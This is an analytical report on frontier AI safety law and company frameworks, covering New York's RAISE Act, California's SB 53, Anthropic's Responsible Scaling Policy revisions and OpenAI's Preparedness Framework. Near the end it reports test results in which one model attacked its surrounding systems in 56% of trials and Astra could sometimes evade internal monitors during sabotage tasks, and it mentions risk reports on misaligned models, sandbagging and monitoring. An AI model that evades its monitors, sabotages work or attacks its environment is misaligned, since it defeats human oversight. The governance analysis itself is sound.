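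New York's statute uses California's main definitions, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million of revenue for a large frontier developer. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

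The most important difference is New York's new office in its Department of Financial Services, which will oversee large developers, report every year and have the power to write regulations to carry out the law. California has no equivalent. Its Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, but under SB 53 it can make rules only to recognise federal reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, so that companies can follow those instead.

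New York's office could make frameworks more specific, for example by setting how much detail a company must give about a capability threshold. The power to carry out a law does not normally include rewriting its definitions, so the legislature would most likely have to vote to change the 10^26 figure.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in cost | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
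| Developers with the main duties | Any that trains a covered model | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The developer, under a duty of reasonable care | The developer | The developer, within any rules the new office writes |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Companies will have to publish and follow their frameworks whether or not the office writes any rules. Any rules it does write may also affect California, because a developer would probably rather publish one framework that satisfies both states than maintain two.

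### Whether 10^26 still catches frontier models

Both laws rely on the assumption that the most capable models take more than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's training figures cast doubt on this, since most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer, including some at the frontier.

This is Anthropic's account of its own models, but the company has little reason to invent it, since the lower threshold it wants would give it more models to report on. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator relying on such estimates could believe that the law covered a model when it didn't, which is a problem because outsiders are supposed to be able to verify whether a model meets the threshold.

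Whether SB 53 covers a model depends on the total operations used in its original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. If a company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the law does not cover the model. If the next version adds another 2 × 10^25 to the same model, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, even if the improvement is small. But if the company instead trains a better model from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, the law does not cover it, because the count starts again from zero.

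This rule deals with one weakness of compute thresholds, because a company can't avoid the law by moving its spending from the first stage of training to later ones. Three kinds of model can still escape:

- a frontier model that its developer trained from scratch with efficient methods
- a small model distilled from a large one, because the law does not mention the compute that went into the teacher
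- a specialised model, such as one trained only on DNA sequences, which is not a foundation model however much compute it takes.

New York's original bill covered some distilled models if they cost more than $5 million. Newsom worried about specialised models in his veto message, but the law he signed, unlike Biden's order, has no separate threshold for biological models.

The law applies to frontier models even if they were trained before 2026. A company's framework has to cover its frontier models generally, but the company must publish a report only when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one.

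A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, so Anthropic would still be subject to the law if most of its models were below 10^26, but most of the law's duties apply to particular models.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover the company's models below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
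| Have a framework and follow it | Not unless the company chooses to include them |
| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Yes, for any foundation model |

The last row comes from a separate part of the law, which refers to foundation models, while the rest refers to frontier models. An employee of Anthropic who assesses these risks could therefore safely warn the state about a dangerous model that the company had no duty to report on. A developer that stayed below 10^26 with every model would have no duties, even if it had the best model in the world and billions of dollars in revenue.

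The threshold still identifies large companies, but it no longer reliably identifies dangerous models. California could lower it to 10^25 without requiring frameworks from small firms, because the revenue condition would still exempt them, though small firms would have to publish basic reports and disclose critical incidents. The exemption partly addresses David Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10^25. Another option is to keep 10^26 for identifying developers and apply the duties to all of a large developer's most capable models, though someone would have to define "most capable".

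SB 1047 might not have handled the problem better. Its agency would have had to adopt a new compute threshold by 1 January 2027, in time to respond to models like these, but the law would still have excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train, so the legislature would still have had to act.

### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with a different problem, discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care, and it allowed but did not require the Attorney General to write rules on matters like impact assessments and notices. The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the duties had applied to anyone, legislators replaced the act with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to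 take effect on 1 January 2027.

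## Anthropic's promise to define its next safety level

California and New York let each large developer decide which model abilities require further precautions. Anthropic had been making such decisions for more than two years when California's law took effect. Its website lists all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can trace what happened to the fourth safety level, which the company left undefined in the first version and promised to define later.

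### The promise of September 2023

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic assigned Claude 2, its model at the time, to ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. It defined ASL-3 by the two triggers described earlier, deliberate misuse and self-copying, and listed the safeguards that level required. Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could steal the model's weights, and it would not release the model until expert testers had tried hard, and failed, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

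Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 abilities and tests before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. In the policy's introduction, it more broadly promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", which a reader could take to include the safeguards.

Since nobody had an ASL-4 system to study, Anthropic thought that definitions written in 2023 would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It still published a guess that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, survive and copy itself in the real world, or greatly speed up a hostile AI programme. The safeguards might include security against theft by states and a positive case that the model would not undermine its developer's controls.

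Anthropic warned that its guesses would probably look little like the final version, but several reappeared, in more precise form, in the thresholds and safeguards it adopted over the next 18 months. It could have put its guess in the table as a provisional value and revised it later, so not knowing the final answer only partly explains why it left the entry blank.

The pause commitment gave Anthropic a reason to define the next level. If a test showed that a model was close to that level of risk, the company would not resume training until it had written the definition and put the matching security in place. But Anthropic also ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

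Anthropic built a safety margin into its testing schedule. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that includes improvements in training methods as well as increases in computation. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

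### Placeholder tests

Anthropic listed five tasks to test for self-copying "as examples and as placeholders" for whatever it would use later. One was to write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and another was to add a feature to a popular web programming tool. A human expert would need roughly two to eight hours for each task. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

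That trigger is easier to reach than "half" suggests. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts at a task has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93^10) of passing it when given ten attempts. Anthropic deliberately set a low bar because a developer can usually turn occasional success into regular success.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and reported four lapses. It had replaced the placeholder tasks with different ones without amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, omitted from other rounds some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and run tests in one field that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

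The lapse over the tasks looks harmless, since Anthropic had said from the start that the tasks would change and believed the new ones were better. But it shows a problem with provisional values in a private policy. Engineers wanted to improve a test quickly, while the written procedure was for the board to approve a new text first. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. The next version of the policy gave the company a great deal of flexibility.

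### From fixed tests to a general case

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. Instead, it would use the best evidence available at the time to make the case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It argued that preset tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

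The new method placed the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, so doubt led to more protection, at least on paper. But outsiders no longer had a pass mark to compare with a result, and Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

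Anthropic also relaxed one provisional threshold. In version 1.0, the ability to self-copy triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later made it a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. The company said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that this level of ability did not need ASL-3 protection. It may well have been right, but companies are also tempted to make such changes as their models get close to a threshold, and outsiders could not tell from the policy whether Anthropic was correcting the threshold or giving in to that temptation.

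The fourth level was still undefined. Anthropic wrote that it was working on the thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards and would add them to the policy. It would then check any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards against those "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. This moved the deadline from a stage of training, as in version 1.0, to deployment, which comes later.

### What the company dropped in March 2025

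Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 31 March 2025. It added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called CBRN-4. A model would reach this threshold if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. The new version also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

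In the same version, Anthropic withdrew the general promise. It wrote in the changelog at the end of the document that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But in the summary on its website, Anthropic described the changes as minor and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

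The company's reason was that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into numbered levels. That fairly describes its own table, where CBRN-4 required stronger security and controls on use, while AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security and a written case about the model's goals. But Anthropic could have kept the promise without the levels by committing to define the next threshold in each field before a model passed the current one. A duty to reconsider a list is weaker because the company can fulfil it by deciding to change nothing.

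A smaller amendment followed on 14 May. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a foreign state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously, the policy had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to come from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time eight days later.

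The company activated them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns help for people with only basic technical training. This was how the rule about the burden of proof was meant to work.

### The dispute over ASL-4

Critics said that Anthropic had removed its promise just before it was due. Anthropic staff replied that the company had specified the thresholds above ASL-3 and had tested the model against them. Both statements can be true because such a commitment has three parts: a threshold that describes a dangerous ability, an evaluation that tests whether a model has it, and a safeguard that the company applies if it does.

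| Part | Above ASL-3, in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two, in words: CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| Evaluations | None fixed in the policy; the company chose its own and, according to staff, ran them |
| Safeguards | A one-line aim for ASL-4 security (protection against theft by states); nothing for ASL-4 controls on use |

The dates support the critics, since Anthropic withdrew the promise 52 days before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, when it was presumably well into developing the model. The staff have the better argument about the thresholds. Anthropic published them in the same document in which it withdrew the promise, so the ASL-4 row was no longer empty in May.

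The evaluations are harder to judge. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised a set procedure for detecting the warning signs of ASL-4, but version 2.2 did not specify which test result would show that a model had reached CBRN-4. Anthropic would reply that it had given up preset tests at every level, for reasons it had published. That position is consistent, but it left the public relying on the company's judgement in the one area where it had promised something more definite.

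The critics were right that the policy contained almost nothing about safeguards. For CBRN-4, the company wrote only that it expected to require the ASL-4 standards and planned to explain them "in a future update". But the more specific wording of the 2023 promise had not covered safeguards, and version 2.1 set a separate deadline for them, under which Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

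On a narrow reading, Anthropic more or less delivered what it had promised for ASL-4, but it dropped the same commitment for the level after. The withdrawal did the public little harm in May 2025. It mattered more later, when models approached the upper thresholds and the company no longer had to define the next level.

### Version 3: plans, recommendations and rivals

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, although its policy did not yet require one.

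Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, no longer defines safety levels in advance. The company still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has, but it found that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid". Anthropic had not yet written the rest of the ASL-4 row, and the new version no longer required it to.

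The new policy centers on a table of four kinds of capability: making known types of chemical or biological weapon, making new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. For each, one column sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions. Another gives recommendations for the whole industry, and the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

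The columns differ most in the rows on new weapons and automated research. In those rows, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models to roughly SL4, a security level that the research institute RAND devised for resisting capable state hackers. For new weapons, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers. Version 2.1 would have required at least security against theft by states for a model that reached AI R&D-5.

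Anthropic also promised to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated public goals, which the company says are "not hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company argues that its models are safe enough or that their benefits justify the risk.

These reports show how arguments have replaced preset controls. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic makes eight claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. For instance, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company noticing. It then lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. A reader learns far more from this than from a statement that a model meets ASL-3. But a developer cannot break a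 rule requiring a strong argument as clearly as it can break one requiring a specific control. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly, and would like outside bodies to judge.

#### The conditions

Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

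An appendix describes what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
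- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers the situation that people who worry about an AI race expect, in which several companies are running close together and at least one is careless. In the April update, the company clarified that it may still pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company rarely has strong evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, so the two conditions that could force a delay may seldom be met.

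#### Karnofsky's defence

On the day the rewrite appeared, Karnofsky (2026) defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was by then on Anthropic's staff but wrote in his own name. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that it had never been bound. He said that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

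The older versions partly support him. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

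Until 2026, the company would pause unless it could point to a reckless rival. Since version 3.0, it has firmly promised to delay only if it can point to a clear lead or to careful rivals. Anthropic did not need to reverse the default to deal with a reckless rival, a situation that had not arisen, because the 2024 exception already covered it. The new text is more candid, though, because a company that expects to use an exception most of the time misleads people by calling it an exception.

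*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. So even careful readers had the impression that Karnofsky wanted to correct. GovAI also points out that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, which set the example that lawmakers partly relied on, has since made its own promise more conditional.

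Anthropic addresses statutory definitions, such as those in SB 53, in separate compliance documents, so the policy is not necessarily the text that California would enforce.

#### Later revisions

Some later revisions have strengthened outside checks. Since 29 April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. A revision on 26 May made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons broader in one respect and narrower in another. It now covers weapons that threaten damage comparable to that of Covid-19, where the earlier text required damage "far beyond" it. But the model now has to be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to help a weapons team significantly.

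Version 3.4, the latest on Anthropic's list as of 2 December, took effect on 8 July. Among other changes, it requires Anthropic to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

### When AI research becomes automated

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It uses this threshold to define the "highly capable" models that trigger the promises about competitors and some external reviews.

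| Version | Test for a dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2 | Effective compute grows as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | The same, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed significantly |

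The first version used a figure of 1,000-fold growth in one year. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold and improvements after the main training run another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these make about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate, compressed into one, would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

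Version 3.0 dropped the number, and readers found the new wording ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 2 April, adopted the first meaning. The two meanings differ because research also needs chips and time. If an experiment occupies a data centre for a month, a researcher who writes the code in half the time still has to wait for the result.

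The company illustrated this with a threefold yearly growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make a ninefold improvement. Doubling that pace means fitting two years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Because each year's gain multiplies the last, doubling a pace of 9-fold a year means improving 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold (2 × 9). An 18-fold improvement is only about 1.3 years of progress at the old pace (log 18 ÷ log 9), so anyone who used 18 as the threshold would announce a doubling when progress had sped up by less than a third.

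Version 3.1 also added a second way to reach the threshold. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

#### The July ruling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses the harder question of whether the threshold has been crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant.

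In a hypothetical case, progress used to be ninefold a year. A chip shortage would now slow it to threefold without AI tools, but with them it stays at ninefold. AI has therefore doubled the pace compared with a world without it, because one year now brings two years' worth of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9). This would have counted as a dramatic acceleration under the April wording. The July wording also requires progress to reach double the best past pace that lasted for at least three generations of models. Here that means 81-fold a year (9 × 9), so the threshold is not met.

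Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If other factors keep cancelling the gains from AI, there is good reason to expect the trend to continue. This makes sense if the danger is speed, but less sense if the danger is that people depend on AI systems they cannot check, because in the example most of the gain already comes from AI. The policy partly covers the danger of dependence in its separate row on sabotage. Those other factors might also disappear. If the company found more chips, progress could jump quickly, and the threshold would give little warning.

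A second, less conspicuous edit in July also makes the threshold harder to reach. The April version required only that a continuing trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while the July version requires that this seem "likely". The company disclosed the first edit and explained it at length in the changelog, where it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The wording requires a comparison with a world without AI assistance, which nobody can observe once every researcher uses it. Anthropic also has to separate the effect of automation from the effects of more staff, more chips and general productivity gains, all of which have been growing at once. Aggregate capabilities have no agreed unit either, so careful people could disagree about whether progress in a given year had doubled. More revisions might make the wording less ambiguous, but they can't provide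 the missing measurements.

### Crossing the threshold

Four months after the July revision, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces this through the filings for the company's public share offering. In an earlier prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment dated 10 November, it stated that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

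A day earlier, the company had concluded in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the other document concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because an acceleration counts whether the company expects it or observes it. Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is also the cautious choice, and it counts against the suspicion that Anthropic raised the threshold in July to avoid reaching it.

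The consequences of crossing the threshold are less demanding than they once would have been. For this row, the company plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development and search the logs for problems, assess its models' behaviour systematically, find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside testers can, and have its Risk Reports reviewed externally. It includes security against theft by states only as a recommendation for the industry.

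Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company completed its goal on finding weaknesses, almost three months before the target date. It had built an automated system for defeating its own protections against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of paid outsiders who had tried to do the same between April and September. The goal had a date and a measure of success, so a reader would have known if the company had missed it. However, the company both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

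Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had promised in 2023 to do this if its safety work fell behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

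The pause is evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule, even when it has a lot of revenue to lose. But it covers only general release, while the 2023 commitment also covered training. The policy, unchanged since July, has no criteria for ending the pause, so the company's management decides that for now.

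## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the industry's shared commitments

Anthropic wrote its first policy on its own initiative, but by May 2024 governments wanted every leading developer to have one. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which left each company to decide how much risk was too much.

### The promise made in Seoul

According to the UK government's press release, each company promised to publish a framework explaining when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would take advice on the thresholds, including from their home governments where appropriate, and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

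The companies had agreed to define intolerable risk by a set date and to follow a very strict fallback rule if they reached it. But the rule could never apply to a company that hadn't defined intolerable risk, and because the commitments were voluntary, nobody could penalise a company for missing the date.

Most of the frameworks that companies eventually published were out by the Paris summit, several only in the week before. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took six. The UK Government added more companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

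*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with a framework. Ten signed in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute also signed in Seoul but were not among the twelve.

Some of the published frameworks lacked the thresholds that the companies had promised. METR catalogued what the twelve had in common, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give its counts:

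| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Requirements on how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |

METR checked only whether an element was present, so a threshold described in a few vague words counted the same as one with a test and a pass mark.

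At the end of the Seoul summit, the governments of 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues were still proposing a method for determining such thresholds.

### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

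OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before the Seoul summit. OpenAI used it to rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below.

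OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, dropped the two lower grades because the company had not used them in its work. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three "tracked" categories. High capabilities significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical ones create a new kind of danger. Both thresholds concern dangers on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

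| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process alone |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems alone, or carries out novel attacks from a general instruction |
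| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The last of the six thresholds is the most numerical. It is also very high, since OpenAI requires progress to be five times as fast, while Anthropic's comparable threshold requires it to double.

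Five other dangers are only "research categories", with no High or Critical threshold of their own:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests
- surviving and replicating without human help
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

A danger must meet five criteria to become a tracked category, including that OpenAI can measure it. This keeps the company from publishing thresholds it cannot apply, but it also means that a severe and plausible danger can go without a threshold because nobody has designed a good test. For example, OpenAI considers nuclear risk likely to be much more severe than radiological risk, but it cannot fully study nuclear risk without access to classified information.

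OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that many persuasion risks needed solutions from society as a whole and did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the beta's Critical level had covered content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He accepted that society also had to respond, but did not think this excused the company.

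#### A duty that depended on an unmeasured ability

A dispute in February 2026 showed how a gap in one part of a policy can affect another. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards and thereby violating California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

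OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

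The framework gives each side some support. The column that describes the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the column that lists the required safeguards doesn't make them conditional on it. OpenAI's reading made a duty in a tracked category depend on a research category that had no threshold. The Midas Project's better argument was that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 allowed this, but OpenAI instead explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

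### A halt until someone writes the safeguards

OpenAI did not specify safeguards for Critical models. In all three tracked categories, its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

This is one of the strictest fallback rules in any company's policy, because the company cannot continue until it specifies what the policy leaves blank. But OpenAI decides when the rule applies. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

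The rule was first tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security controls but continued other work on the model.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. For a Critical model, the framework uses the stronger word "halt". OpenAI could answer that it had not found the model to be Critical and had only failed to rule that out. Anthropic's policy treated those two situations alike, for example when the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company only forecasts will reach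 Critical, but its table ties the halt to reaching the threshold.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It later explained that the two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The clearest pause that summer was therefore a response to an incident, not an application of the rule about Critical models.

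OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Because OpenAI announced both findings together, it never publicly reported having a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the situation that would most clearly have required a halt.

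Even so, OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it formally rated the model as Critical, and delayed research to do so. Its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The rule seems to have given the company a strong reason to act early, as a good fallback should.

#### Whether the blank is full

OpenAI did say that safeguards for a Critical cyber model must stop malicious people from using it to attack well-protected systems, and must detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. The company published test results for both requirements. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack the systems around it instead of solving its task, Sol attempted an attack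 56% of the time and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but outsiders have no required score to compare them with. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so 91.5% may be enough, but readers cannot tell whether 80% would have stopped the release. Not all the results are reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and, when testers told it to, could sometimes evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

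The expected update to the framework did not arrive before the first Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August. Most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The current wording of the halt rule dates from April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced that version by early December 2026, although its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. The halt rule therefore remains in the written framework, and it still covers biology and self-improvement, where OpenAI has yet to rate any model as Critical.

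#### Deciding that a threshold has been reached

When the 2025 framework appeared, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and said the Critical one sounded "extremely high". A model reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months later.

The decision still involved a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes how company experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. Astra broke out of a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and out of the official release after another 12. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

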